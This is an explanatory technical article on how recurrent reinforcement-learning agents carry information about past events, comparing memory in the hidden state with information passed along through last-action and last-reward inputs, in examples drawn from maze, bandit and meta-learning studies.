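# Last-action and last-reward inputs as carriers of past events in recurrent agents

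## How recurrent agents receive their last action and reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. At every step, many such agents receive their previous action and the reward that followed it, along with a view of their surroundings. That action and reward together are the *one-step trace*. The trace makes memory in these agents harder to study because, when an agent's behaviour depends on something that happened long ago, the agent can be using an internally stored record of the event or reacting to what it did and received one step earlier.

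*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze task that Bakker introduced in 2002. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it observes a cue with one of two patterns, depending on whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the far end. After that, every stretch of corridor looks the same, and the junction looks the same whichever side the goal is on. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 4 for a correct turn at the junction and loses 1 for a wrong one. If a trained agent consistently turns the correct way, what carried the information about the cue to the junction, many steps after the cue dropped out of view?

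### The parts of the agent

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn the information it has into a probability for each action. An agent that can observe the complete state of its world doesn't need past observations to choose well. The maze is *partially observable*, meaning that the current observation leaves out information that matters for the choice. The view at the junction doesn't show which side the goal is on, so an agent with only that view has to guess. An *episode* is one run of the task, from the cue to the turn.

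The full history of an episode grows with every step, so most designs compress it. A *recurrent network* is a neural network that passes some of its activations, called its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. (Papers in this area sometimes also use "hidden state" for the part of the world the agent can't observe.) A hidden state is a *sufficient statistic* of the history if it allows decisions as good as those made from the whole history, but training isn't guaranteed to produce such a state.

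Here, *recall* means only the use of information about an earlier event that the hidden state has carried to the current decision. A correct turn at the junction counts as recall only if the cue reached the decision this way. The network's weights can't carry the cue, because they stay fixed after training while the goal's side changes at random between episodes.

### What arrives at each step

With the one-step trace among its inputs, a recurrent agent follows two rules:

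$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(h_t)$$

The network $g$ computes a new hidden state $h_t$ from the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, the current observation $o_t$, the last action $a_{t-1}$ and the reward $r_{t-1}$ from that action. The policy $\pi$ maps $h_t$ to action probabilities, and the agent samples its next action from them.

At step 0 in the maze, the agent observes the cue. There is no previous action or reward yet, so placeholders fill those two inputs. The network computes $h_0$ and the agent draws $a_0$, say "east". The environment moves the agent one cell along and returns a reward of −0.1 with a new observation. At step 1, the network receives $h_0$, the plain corridor, "east" and −0.1. It computes $h_1$, and the agent draws $a_1$. At step 2, the action input holds $a_1$ instead of $a_0$, so information from $a_0$ is lost unless $h_1$ retains it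 or it affected the choice of $a_1$.

The hidden state $h_{t-1}$ determines only the probability of each action, so if the policy has any randomness, the action input adds information by specifying which action the agent sampled. If the agent always took its most probable action, $h_{t-1}$ would determine $a_{t-1}$, and the network could in principle compute it without the input. The input passes through $h_t$ before it affects the next choice, so a researcher who finds the last action encoded in $h_t$ may only have found the input that just arrived. For example, when Schlegel and colleagues plotted the hidden states of networks with an action input, on a different task, the points separated by previous action. Evidence of recall has to concern information that came in through $h_{t-1}$.

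Some papers number the reward that follows $a_t$ as $r_{t+1}$, so the last-reward input at step $t$ is $r_t$ instead of $r_{t-1}$. Others let the observation reach the policy directly. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the choice as a function of both $o_t$ and a hidden state that the network computed before $o_t$ arrived. These differences don't change the question about the cue.

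### The two designs of 2016

The last action and reward are standard inputs in *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which designers train an agent on many related tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. A common test is the bandit problem, in which the agent has to discover the payout rates of a row of slot machines ("arms"), with new rates in each task. Training slowly sets the agent's weights, which then stay fixed, so any learning about a new task has to happen in its activations as it acts.

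Two groups published this kind of agent in 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network four inputs per step: the observation, the last action, the last reward and a termination flag, which is 1 when the last step ended an episode. The agent plays several episodes of the same task in a row, called a trial. The hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only when a new trial brings a new task. The first step of a trial has no previous step to report, so they set the reward and the flag to zero and used the code for action 0 as the last action. Action 0 is also a real action, so the action input alone does not mark the start of a trial.

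In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) fed back the last action and last reward in the same way but gave the network different inputs alongside them.

| | Duan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Last action and last reward | yes | yes |
| Observation | yes (a constant in bandit tasks) | in two of six experiments |
| Termination flag | yes | no |
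| Current time step | no | in five of six experiments |
| Hidden state resets | at each new trial | at each new episode |

The apparent disagreement in the last row is mostly a difference in vocabulary. For Wang and colleagues, every episode is a new task, so both designs reset the hidden state when the task changes. They use "trial" for a smaller unit within an episode, such as one pull of an arm. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reverses the terms of RL², calling the single run a trial and the series an episode. The time-step input is a substantive difference, because an agent that has it can follow a rule such as "explore early, settle later" without keeping its own count of steps.

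Designers give the agent its last action and reward as inputs because it cannot learn a task with an unknown reward rule from observations alone. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that the agent needs to see the rewards, and that a reward is of little use without the action that earned it. Duan and colleagues aimed more broadly to give the network everything that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm would receive.

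Beck and colleagues include the trace in the observation, which they write as $o_t = (s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$, where $s_t$ is the state of the underlying task. This changes what "memoryless" means, because a policy that depends only on the current $o_t$ still uses information from one step back. A clearer name is *trace-only policy*, meaning a policy that has no hidden state and selects actions from the current observation, last action and last reward.

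Not every recurrent agent receives its last action and reward as inputs. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2022) tabulates 18 earlier implementations. Nine feed back both the action and the reward, including all six built for meta-reinforcement learning. Five feed back only the action, and four give the network only observations. In those four, last-action and last-reward inputs cannot explain any of the agent's behavior, though its surroundings still can.

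### Routes from an early event to a later choice

Under the update rule, information about the cue can affect the turn only through one of the four arguments of $g$.

The cue can come through $h_{t-1}$, which is the *hidden-state route*. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, left the recurrent part of their agents at its random initial weights and trained the layers around it. The frozen networks still supported recall over hundreds of steps. Even an untrained recurrent network therefore keeps some record of the past, which the agent can use if the later layers learn to extract it.

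Information about the cue can also reach the agent through $a_{t-1}$. If the agent acts differently after a north cue than after a south cue, the next step's action input reveals which cue it was, and the agent can choose its next action to preserve that information. This path, by which a chosen action returns as an input and influences the next choice, is the *action loop*, and it needs no hidden state. The agent also receives the last reward, which indicates how the environment responded and can make earlier history unnecessary. For example, an agent that was just rewarded for pulling an arm has a reason to pull it again, even if it has no record of earlier rewards.

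Finally, the agent can make a lasting change in the world and observe it later, so that the information arrives through $o_t$. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reader who folds down the corner of a page. The paper calls such an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that some other particular observation came earlier. Information about the past that is stored outside the network and returns through its inputs is *external memory*. The agent's own position can serve this purpose, as a folded page does. Each new action overwrites the action input, but a mark such as a folded corner remains while the reader does other things.

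An agent can use several of these at once. Li and colleagues treat the hidden state and the environment's state as one joint system, largely because each continually affects the other as the agent acts.

In Bakker's maze, an agent that reliably turns the correct way at the junction must have used its hidden state to remember the cue. Whichever cue it saw, it arrives having just moved east and lost 0.1 points, and the junction gives the same observation. It also can't pass the cue along through its choice of actions on the way, because every move east resets the last-action and last-reward inputs to the same values. This conclusion depends on the layout of the maze, and a small change would undo it. If two different actions both moved the agent forward, it could keep using one after a north cue and the other after a south cue, so that its last action would indicate the cue. If the corridor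 were wide enough to walk along either side, and the agent could sense the walls, its position could indicate the cue instead.

### Why success does not reveal the route

A success rate measures whether the final choice depends on the cue. Any of the routes can produce that dependence, so when a task allows more than one, the success rate alone does not show which the agent used.

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reproduce a time interval. The agent looks at a simulated screen and acts by shifting its gaze. It sees one flash and then, 10 to 100 frames later, a second. It must wait for the same interval again before moving its gaze to a target. An agent with a recurrent network learned this almost perfectly. An agent with no recurrence, whose only input was the current image, also learned the task, but more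 slowly and less accurately. In the recurrent agent, activity in the hidden state climbed until the second flash and then fell back. Its gaze stayed near the starting point between the flashes and then moved in a straight line to the target, arriving at the right time. The non-recurrent agent moved its gaze along a fixed path between the flashes and then along another path towards the target. It could tell how much time had passed because the current image showed how far its gaze had moved.

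Those two agents at least differed in accuracy. *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development* (Carvalho and Nolfi, 2016) provides a closer match. Carvalho and Nolfi evolved simulated robots to find their way through a maze with two junctions in a row. Two green markers in the first corridor, each on the left or the right, showed which way to turn at each junction. None of the robots received its last action or a reward as input, so only its internal activations or its position could carry the information from the markers.

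The best robot without any internal state reached the correct one of four destinations in 71.7% of 600 trials. It drifted towards one side or the other as it passed the markers, and its position and heading then determined each turn. Two kinds of robot with internal neurons did better. In the first, each neuron's activity depended partly on its own previous activity, and the best robot succeeded in 92.8% of trials. In the second, the neurons also had recurrent connections among themselves, and the best robot succeeded in 96.3%, which was not significantly different statistically from the best robot of the first kind.

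Carvalho and Nolfi then moved the robots, mid-run, to a position and heading that belonged to a different destination. The robot without recurrent connections went where its new position led in 98% of cases, as did the robot with no internal state. Its internal activations helped it steer more reliably, but from the end of the first corridor onward they did not carry the destination. The robot with recurrent connections returned to its original destination in 60% of cases, which it could not have done from position alone. Its internal record of the destination was short-lived. When they held the robot still for one second after the move, it recovered in only 20% of cases, and after three seconds it did not recover at all.

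## The view that the hidden state does the remembering

Carvalho and Nolfi's recurrent robot lost its internal record of where it was going within three seconds. An agent that plays a bandit well needs a record that lasts for the whole task and improves with every pull. One reading of recurrent meta-learning agents is that the hidden state holds this record, and the network adds the last action and reward to it as new evidence. Duan and colleagues argue that training forces the agent to integrate all its past actions and rewards, because different tasks call for different strategies.

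### What a good bandit player has to store

Suppose that each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise, that the arms are independent, and that every payout probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures on an arm, Bayes' rule gives an expected payout of

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) note in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that an optimal bandit player needs to remember only the number of successes and failures on each arm, which is four numbers for two arms. These counts are a sufficient statistic of the history, so the order of the outcomes makes no difference.

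The one-step trace is exactly what an agent needs to keep the counts up to date:

$$n_t = n_{t-1} + e(a_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

Here $n_t$ is the list of counts, and $e$ is all zeros except for a 1 in the place for that arm and outcome. The rule has the same form as the update of a recurrent network, with the counts in place of the hidden state. The trace supplies only the increment, so the total has to be stored elsewhere. With two arms there are only four possible traces, but 20 pulls can produce 1,771 different sets of counts.

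For example, suppose an agent has pulled arm B twice without reward and then arm A ten times. In one history, A gave a reward on the first nine pulls but not the tenth, and in another it never gave a reward. Both histories end with the same trace of arm A and no reward. A's expected reward is 0.83 after the first history and 0.08 after the second, while B's is 0.25 after both. The agent should therefore stay with A in the first case and switch to B in the second, but a trace-only policy is equally likely to switch in both.

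So the counts are enough for good play, but does a good agent need them? Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that classical results leave this question open. They prove that an optimal agent can work from a *belief state*, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given the history. They don't prove that it has to. Nayebi proves a version of the missing half for agents that bet on future events. Suppose the two sides of a bet win with probabilities $\tfrac12+m$ and $\tfrac12-m$. An agent that takes the worse side with probability $w$ loses a fraction

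$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

of the best achievable success rate. Now take two histories that call for opposite bets, where the better side wins 80% of the time. Then $m = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.75w$. An agent that can't tell the histories apart bets the same way after both, so its two values of $w$ add up to 1, and it loses 37.5% on average. To do better, it must have something different to go on after each history.

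The same reasoning applies to the bandit example. The trace and the number of pulls are the same after both histories, so the difference has to be in the hidden state. The agent may still store less than the exact counts, because it can merge histories that never require different choices.

### Scores on bandit tasks

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with several strategies designed for bandits. The strongest theoretical standard was the *Gittins index*, a number that depends only on an arm's own record. It is the guaranteed payment per pull that would be as attractive as playing the arm with the option to quit at any time. An untried arm has an expected payout of 0.5 but a higher index, because the agent can leave if the arm turns out badly. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal when play continues forever and later rewards count for less.

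Three simpler strategies also use each arm's record. Greedy pulls the arm with the highest estimated payout. UCB1 adds a bonus for arms it has tried less often. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout rate for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 bandit problems.

| Strategy | 100 pulls, 10 arms | 500 pulls, 50 arms |
|---|---|---|
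| Random choice | 49.9 | 249.6 |
| Greedy | 77.1 | 402.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 76.7 | 427.2 |
| UCB1 | 82.4 | 457.6 |
| Gittins index | 82.8 | 463.7 |
| RL² | 83.5 | 438.9 |

RL² could slightly outperform the Gittins index in the shorter task because play stopped after a fixed number of pulls, and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate the index. In the longer task it fell about 5% short of the index. The same network reached the Gittins level when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate the Gittins strategy's choices, so it could store enough information, and the shortfall came from reinforcement learning failing to find the best use of that memory.

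On two-armed bandit tasks with 100 pulls, Wang and colleagues' agent outperformed UCB and Thompson sampling but not the Gittins index. Without its reward input, it performed at chance, as one would expect if the network had no evidence to accumulate.

These scores are hard to reach without a long record, but neither comparison included a serious trace-only policy. The obvious candidate is *win-stay lose-shift*, which repeats the last action if it brought a reward and changes it otherwise. This rule abandons even an excellent arm after one unrewarded pull. Mikulik and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by training networks without recurrence that received only the last few steps. Short windows sharply reduced performance, and the benefit of longer ones depended on the task.

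### Adjusting to a changing world

In a *restless* bandit, reward probabilities change during play, so old outcomes gradually become misleading. Wang and colleagues used such a task to test whether an agent could adjust how quickly it discounted the past. The two arms gave rewards with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and $p$ changed rarely in some 100-pull episodes and often in others. The agent could distinguish the two kinds of episode only by the pattern of rewards.

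They described its behavior with the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of learning in psychology:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

$V$ is the estimated value of an arm, $r$ is the latest reward, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The closer $\alpha$ is to 1, the more weight the estimate gives to the latest outcome over earlier ones. The network contains no such parameter, so Wang and colleagues looked for the value of $\alpha$ that best reproduced the agent's choices in each block of ten similar episodes. The fitted rate was higher in the volatile episodes. They ran the same analysis on a real Rescorla-Wagner learner whose rate stayed at 0.5, and letting the fitted rate vary by block didn't improve the fit. The agent also earned more than this learner, although 0.5 was the best fixed rate for the task.

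An agent that adjusts its learning rate must have some estimate of how often the arms have been changing, and it can't get that estimate from a single action and reward. A policy that used only those two inputs would give up on a losing arm just as readily in a stable episode as in a volatile one.

However, the fitted rates are indirect evidence of such an adjustment. Allowing for random lapses improved the fit, so the agent didn't follow the Rescorla-Wagner rule exactly. When a model is only roughly right, its fitted parameters can shift with the sequence of wins and losses, even if the agent's way of choosing stays the same. The control learner followed the rule, so it couldn't reveal this problem. A *same-trace test* would be more direct. It compares an agent's choices after different histories that end in the same observation, last action and last reward. Here, the histories would come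 from calm and volatile episodes.

### Remembering which image paid

In bandit tasks, the agent has to remember only a few numbers. Wang and colleagues also adapted a task in which the agent has to remember what something looked like. In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food, and shuffled their positions between trials. After practice with many pairs, the monkeys needed only one trial with a new pair to learn which object to choose.

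In the adapted version, the agent faces a simulated screen and can turn its view left, turn it right or do nothing. It must first keep a cross in the center of its view for at least four time steps, which earns 0.2 points. Two photographs then appear, one on each side. The agent selects a photograph by turning to center it, and gains 1 point if it is correct or loses 1 if it is not. Both photographs disappear, and the cross returns ten time steps later. The same pair appears for up to ten trials, with their sides chosen at random each time.

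A trained agent chose correctly from the second trial onward, whichever photograph it had tried first, even with photographs that had not appeared in training. Even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached the maximum score with a two-layer recurrent network, and 26% with a single layer.

By the time the agent has to choose again, the last-reward input no longer holds the result of the previous trial. The most recent reward is the 0.2 for looking at the cross, which is the same whatever happened on that trial. Remembering which side gave the reward wouldn't help either, because the photographs may have swapped places.

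The agent's own actions could still carry a little information across the gap. One choice among three actions can hold at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, which is far too little to describe a photograph, but one bit could be enough. The agent could compare any two photographs by a fixed rule, such as which is brighter, and carry forward only whether the brighter or the darker one was rewarded, by turning left during the gap in one case and right in the other. The gap of ten time steps also spans only two or three decisions, because the agent repeats each chosen action for four time steps.

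Two details of the task make this strategy difficult. The photographs vanish as soon as the agent selects one, so it can't see which one earned the reward when the reward arrives. The agent must then keep the cross within 3.5 degrees of the center, but a single turn moves its view by about 4.4 degrees. If it starts from the center, it therefore has to do nothing, and that action replaces whatever the last-action input held. The bit could then be stored only in something like the exact direction of the agent's view, slightly to the left or right of the cross, which would be a form of external memory. Recall is the more likely explanation, but Wang and colleagues didn't test the alternatives.

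### Looking for beliefs in the hidden state

In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) try to establish more directly what the hidden state contains. They propose that it acts as a belief state about which task the agent is in. They compared RL² with an agent they call RL¹, which loses its hidden state after every episode but is told which task it faces from the second episode on. They reason that if the two agents behave alike, the hidden state of RL² must carry a belief about the task.

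In the bandit task, one of two arms always gave a reward and the other never did. Both agents guessed on the first of ten pulls and were right on the other nine, an average of 9.5 correct pulls. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both agents searched for the goal in the first episode and went straight to it in the second.

This comparison doesn't isolate the hidden state, because RL² also receives the trace. Win-stay lose-shift scores 9.5 on the same bandit, since the first outcome shows which arm gives the reward. In the corridor, RL² starts the second episode with the successful direction as its last action, and repeating that action leads to the goal.

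Mikulik and colleagues examined the hidden state itself. They trained agents on two-armed bandits with 20 pulls and gave the same actions and rewards to a Bayes-optimal player, which keeps the counts. They trained one network to translate the agents' hidden states into counts, and another to translate counts into hidden states. For each direction, they checked how close the translation came to the real state and whether a player using the translated state earned as much reward.

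Translating hidden states into counts worked well on both measures. When they translated counts into hidden states and put those into the trained agent, its rewards didn't always match the optimal player's. They attribute this to the agent storing more than it needs. A success, a failure and a success give the same counts as a failure and two successes, but the network may represent the two sequences differently. Their method may also have contributed. For the simplest bandit, they set only the four directions in which the hidden state varied most and left the rest of its 512 dimensions at their averages. Those four covered 96% of the variation, but the agent's choices could depend on the remainder.

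Kuo, Dabney and colleagues later found the same mismatch in 40-pull bandits (*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, 2025). RL² earned close to the optimal reward, but they couldn't accurately reconstruct its recurrent layer from the four counts. They also built an agent whose recurrent network learned to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate network chose the actions. It earned about as much as RL², but a narrow layer between its two networks matched the counts much more closely, so agents can earn similar rewards with very different records of the past.

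The difference affected rewards in a harder task. An agent had to choose between two doors, one of which hid a tiger, and could give up a small amount of reward to listen for clues. When the tiger sometimes moved and only 70% of the clues were correct, the predictive agent came close to the optimal reward and RL² did not.

### From decoding to use

If a researcher can decode the counts from a hidden state, the information is present, but the agent may not use it. Mikulik and colleagues found that they could often translate the hidden states of untrained networks into the optimal player's states about as accurately as those of trained ones. They suspect that a large random network maps almost every history to a different hidden state, so a flexible enough decoder can recover nearly anything about the past. Kuo and colleagues saw a similar effect and concluded that decoding measures only correlation.

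Training seems to change what the hidden state retains. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) measured how much information hidden states carried about different parts of an optimal belief. Over training, the amount rose for variables that mattered to the task and fell for the others. A random network would not be expected to favor the useful variables. But measuring the information in a hidden state can't establish that the policy uses it.

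In bandits, an agent that has settled on an arm keeps pulling it, so a decoder could recover part of the counts from the last action alone. A fair comparison would require training a second decoder on only the trace and treating only what the first decoder recovers beyond that as possible evidence of recall.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) used tasks in which the trace carries much less information. In one, a binary number grows by one digit per step. The agent chooses about half the digits, and the environment picks the others at random. The only reward comes at the end, if the number is divisible by three. To choose well, the agent has to keep track of the remainder, which depends on every digit so far.

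With a weak training algorithm, the agent reached 51% of the best achievable success rate, barely above the 48% for random play. A linear decoder was hardly more accurate than always guessing the most common remainder. With five times as much training, the agent reached 95% of the best achievable rate, and the decoder was 34 percentage points more accurate than that guess. Good performance and a decodable record therefore occurred together in this task. Across a wider set of tasks, however, Allchin found a few agents that earned high rewards although the decoder couldn't recover the state they were supposed to be tracking.

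Allchin tests whether the agent uses the stored information by editing the hidden state. The edit pushes the hidden state toward the pattern that the decoder associates with another state of the task, such as a different remainder, and Allchin checks whether the agent's preferred action changes to match. An equally large push in a random direction serves as a control. Because the inputs stay the same, it is evidence that the agent uses the stored information if the action changes to match the edited state and the control doesn't produce the same change.

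Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden states of trained agents that had settled into a repeating pattern of activity, and the pattern soon returned. The network may have corrected the error by itself, or later inputs may have restored the lost information. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to look at the first choice after the disturbance, before new inputs can restore the information.

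## The view that the last action and reward can do the remembering

The last action is one input that can restore information missing from an agent's hidden state. It covers only a single step, but because the agent receives each action as input at the next step, a sequence of actions can preserve information about a much older event.

### How one step can carry an old event

Suppose a corridor like the one in Bakker's maze had two ways of moving forward, a hop and a stride, that covered the same distance and incurred the same penalty. A trace-only policy could then solve the task with six rules.

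| Current observation | Last action | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| North cue | none | hop |
| South cue | none | stride |
| Corridor | hop | hop |
| Corridor | stride | stride |
| Junction | hop | turn north |
| Junction | stride | turn south |

After a north cue, the agent hops. At the next step the cue is out of view, but the action input is "hop", so the agent hops again. This repeats until the agent reaches the junction. Each input contains only the previous step's action, but that action depends on the cue through the actions before it. A recurrent agent that followed these rules would turn the correct way even if its hidden state retained nothing from earlier steps.

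### How much an action can hold

If an agent has $|A|$ actions, its last-action input can take only $|A|$ values, so it carries at most $\log_2 |A|$ bits from one step to the next. With four actions, that is 2 bits. A longer chain of actions doesn't raise the limit, because each action overwrites the one before. In a two-armed bandit the limit is 1 bit, but an agent would need almost 11 bits to distinguish the 1,771 sets of counts that 20 pulls can produce.

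Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, can hold more. An agent could steer at 0.50 after one event and 0.52 after another, and the difference might hardly affect where it goes. With unlimited precision, one number could store any amount of information, but in practice noise sets a limit. Suppose the agent can vary its command within a range of 0.1 without harm, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 affects every command. Values 0.02 apart are then fairly easy to tell apart, so the agent has six to choose from, or about 2.6 bits.

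To keep that information, the policy has to round the last command to the nearest of the six values and aim for that value again. If it repeated the last command unrounded, the noise would accumulate to a standard deviation of 0.025 after 25 steps, which is more than the gap between neighboring values.

### How copying errors build up

Discrete actions can go wrong too, because an agent that samples its actions will sometimes choose a different one from the one it most favors. Suppose there are two actions, and each copy has an independent probability $\varepsilon$ of switching to the wrong one. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the action still matches the original event after $k$ copies. The next copy is right if the last one was right and the agent repeats it, or if the last one was wrong and the agent switches back by accident:

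$$p_{k+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_k + \varepsilon\,(1-p_k)$$

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

$$p_{k+1} - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p_k - \tfrac12\right),$$

so every copy shrinks the advantage over guessing by the same factor. If the first action always matches the event, then $p_0 = 1$ and

$$p_k = \tfrac12\left(1 + (1-2\varepsilon)^k\right).$$

If each copy has a 1% chance of error, the action is right with probability 0.91 after 10 copies and 0.68 after 50. After 50 copies, it carries only about a tenth of a bit of information about the event.

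Error rates are often higher during training, when many algorithms choose some actions at random to explore. For example, Schlegel and colleagues had their agents act at random 10% of the time. With two actions, half of those random choices would match the intended action, so the error rate would be 5%. An action copied 10 times would then be right with probability 0.67. The action loop is therefore least reliable while the agent is still learning to use it. A trained agent that always takes its most probable action makes no such errors and could preserve a bit indefinitely.

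Information in the hidden state doesn't have to pass through the choice of an action, so errors in that choice don't directly affect it. An agent could also carry information through both its hidden state and its actions, using the hidden state to correct occasional errors in the actions.

### When storing conflicts with acting

In the hop-and-stride corridor, the agent can store the cue without losing reward because both actions are equally good. It has no such choice in the original maze, from Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, where it can move north, east, south or west but only east leads toward the junction. The corridors are between 5 and 70 cells long. The agent loses 0.1 points for standing still or making a wrong turn and gains 4 for a correct turn.

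The agent could mark a north cue by walking into the north wall, losing 0.1 points, but its first step east would overwrite that last action and reward. A policy that relies only on these two inputs to remember the cue therefore chooses correctly at the junction half the time. It earns at most 1.95 points on average, compared with 4 for an agent that remembers the cue.

Bakker's network was an *LSTM*, a recurrent network with special cells for holding information over long gaps. It received only the current observation, so it could not use a last-action input to remember the cue, yet it learned the task in all ten runs for every corridor length up to 50. Schlegel and colleagues later tested several recurrent networks on the maze, most of which received the last action. Typical performance was similar across them, and a network without that input was the most successful and consistent, as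 one might expect when the input carries no information about the cue.

Most tasks probably lie between these two corridors, with alternatives that are nearly as good as the best action. Suppose a stride carries a slightly larger penalty than a hop. A correct turn is worth 4.1 points more than a wrong one, so carrying the cue through 10 copies with a 1% error rate per copy gains the agent about 1.7 points per episode over guessing. The agent strides about half the time, so storing the cue is worthwhile if the extra penalty per stride is at most about 0.3 points. With 50 copies, the gain falls to about 0.75 points and the largest worthwhile extra penalty to about 0.03. Longer delays make this kind of storage less attractive because the agent incurs the extra penalty more often and gets a less reliable record.

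### What the last reward adds

An agent chooses its next action but can influence its next reward only indirectly. The last-reward input contains the result of one step until the next reward replaces it. To keep that information longer, the agent has to encode it in an action or in its hidden state.

For example, suppose an agent opens a box that may contain a reward, then walks down the hop-and-stride corridor, where no step brings any reward. At the end it must choose one door if the box was full and another if it was empty. By then its last reward is zero in both cases. But if it hopped all the way after finding a reward and strode all the way after finding none, its last action still shows whether the box was full.

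Win-stay lose-shift also converts a reward into an action, since the agent's choice of arm depends on whether the previous pull was rewarded. But in a bandit like Alver and Precup's, the information doesn't have to last, because every pull reveals it again.

An agent can sometimes produce a particular reward on purpose, as when it walks into a wall in Bakker's maze and receives −0.1. It can then use the last-reward input, as well as the last-action input, to record a past event. This record also lasts only one step, and renewing it may reduce the agent's total reward.

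### Networks that feed back their outputs

The action loop resembles an older type of recurrent network that feeds back only its past outputs. Jordan proposed the best-known example in the 1986 report *Serial order*. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) explains that a fixed input, the "plan", specifies which sequence of actions to produce, and the network's previous output is fed back as another input so that earlier responses can shape later ones. Elman's own design fed back the activations of the hidden units instead, which is the hidden-state route.

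*Jordan (1986)* (2002), a short summary of Jordan's work, describes the network's state as "not hidden but fully observable", meaning that anyone who can see the outputs can also see what the network carries forward. During training, designers can therefore feed back the correct previous output instead of the one the network produced, and Jordan found that this speeds up learning. Reinforcement learning usually provides no correct actions to feed back. Jordan also disturbed trained networks and found that they returned to the sequences they had learned, so small errors need not accumulate if training has made the network correct them.

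Many Jordan networks retain more than the last output. Miyata, who built a model from two of these networks, explains that the units receiving the previous output also connect to themselves, which lets them store a history of outputs.

Siegelmann, Horne and Giles (1997), in *Computational Capabilities of Recurrent NARX Neural Networks*, studied networks that have no hidden state and instead receive a window of their recent inputs and outputs. They proved that if the outputs are continuous, such a network can imitate any network from a broad class of ordinary recurrent ones, and can therefore compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, can compute. The imitating network outputs the activation of each imitated unit in turn and then a special marker value, so it needs $N+1$ steps to reproduce one step of a network with $N$ units.

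The result changes if the inputs and outputs are binary. The network is then a *finite memory machine*, meaning a fixed number of its most recent inputs and outputs always determine its state. It can't distinguish two histories that end in the same recent inputs and outputs. Bakker's corridor creates this situation for an agent that has no hidden state and always walks straight to the junction. Once the corridor is longer than the window, the window contains the same inputs and actions for both cues.

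Siegelmann and colleagues also showed that a binary network can overcome this limit if it has extra steps in which to output a record of its state. An agent in Bakker's maze could do something similar if its inputs included its last two actions. After a north cue, it would walk into the north wall before every step east, and after a south cue, it would only go east. At the junction, its last two actions would be "north, east" after a north cue and "east, east" after a south cue. In a corridor of 10 cells, the agent would lose about one point after a north cue and nothing after a south cue, much less than it would gain from knowing which way to turn. An agent that receives only its last action can't use this method.

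These results concern what networks can represent, which a network may still fail to learn. Lin, Horne and colleagues examined learning directly in *Learning long-term dependencies is not as difficult with NARX networks* (1995). In their simplest task, the first input to a single neuron indicated one of two classes, and the neuron had to report the class after up to 200 steps, some of them noisy. They set the feedback so that the neuron had two stable outputs, 0.71 and −0.71. Noise of up to 0.155 per step could not switch it between them, so a loop through the output could hold one bit reliably.

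The neuron had to learn how to respond to the first few inputs. It succeeded with longer sequences when it received its last three or six outputs than when it received only the most recent one. In a second task, networks had to report, after a stretch of noise, whether a string contained an odd number of ones. With 10 to 35 steps of noise, networks that received only their last output were right about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for those that received their last two or three.

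Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how such networks learn. Training calculates how a small change at each earlier step would have affected the final error, and this effect usually shrinks as the calculation goes further back. An output fed back after six steps gives the calculation a shortcut across all six, but one fed back after a single step gives it none, so the advantage doesn't extend to agents that receive only their last action. The networks in the study also had continuous outputs, which let the calculation pass back through them. When an agent samples one of several discrete actions, a small change in the network usually leaves the chosen action the same, so standard training methods don't pass the calculation back through it.

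### Actions that only write to memory

Storing and acting stop competing if the agent has separate actions for storing. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999), gave agents without hidden state one bit of external memory. The agent received the bit along with each observation, and had two additional actions, one that set the bit to 1 and one that cleared it to 0.

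In one task, a cart drives along a track to pick up a load and then returns to deliver it. The cart can't sense whether it is loaded, and the positions between the two ends all look the same. One bit of memory is enough. The agent sets the bit to 1 at the unloading end and drives right while it is 1, then clears it at the loading end and drives left while it is 0.

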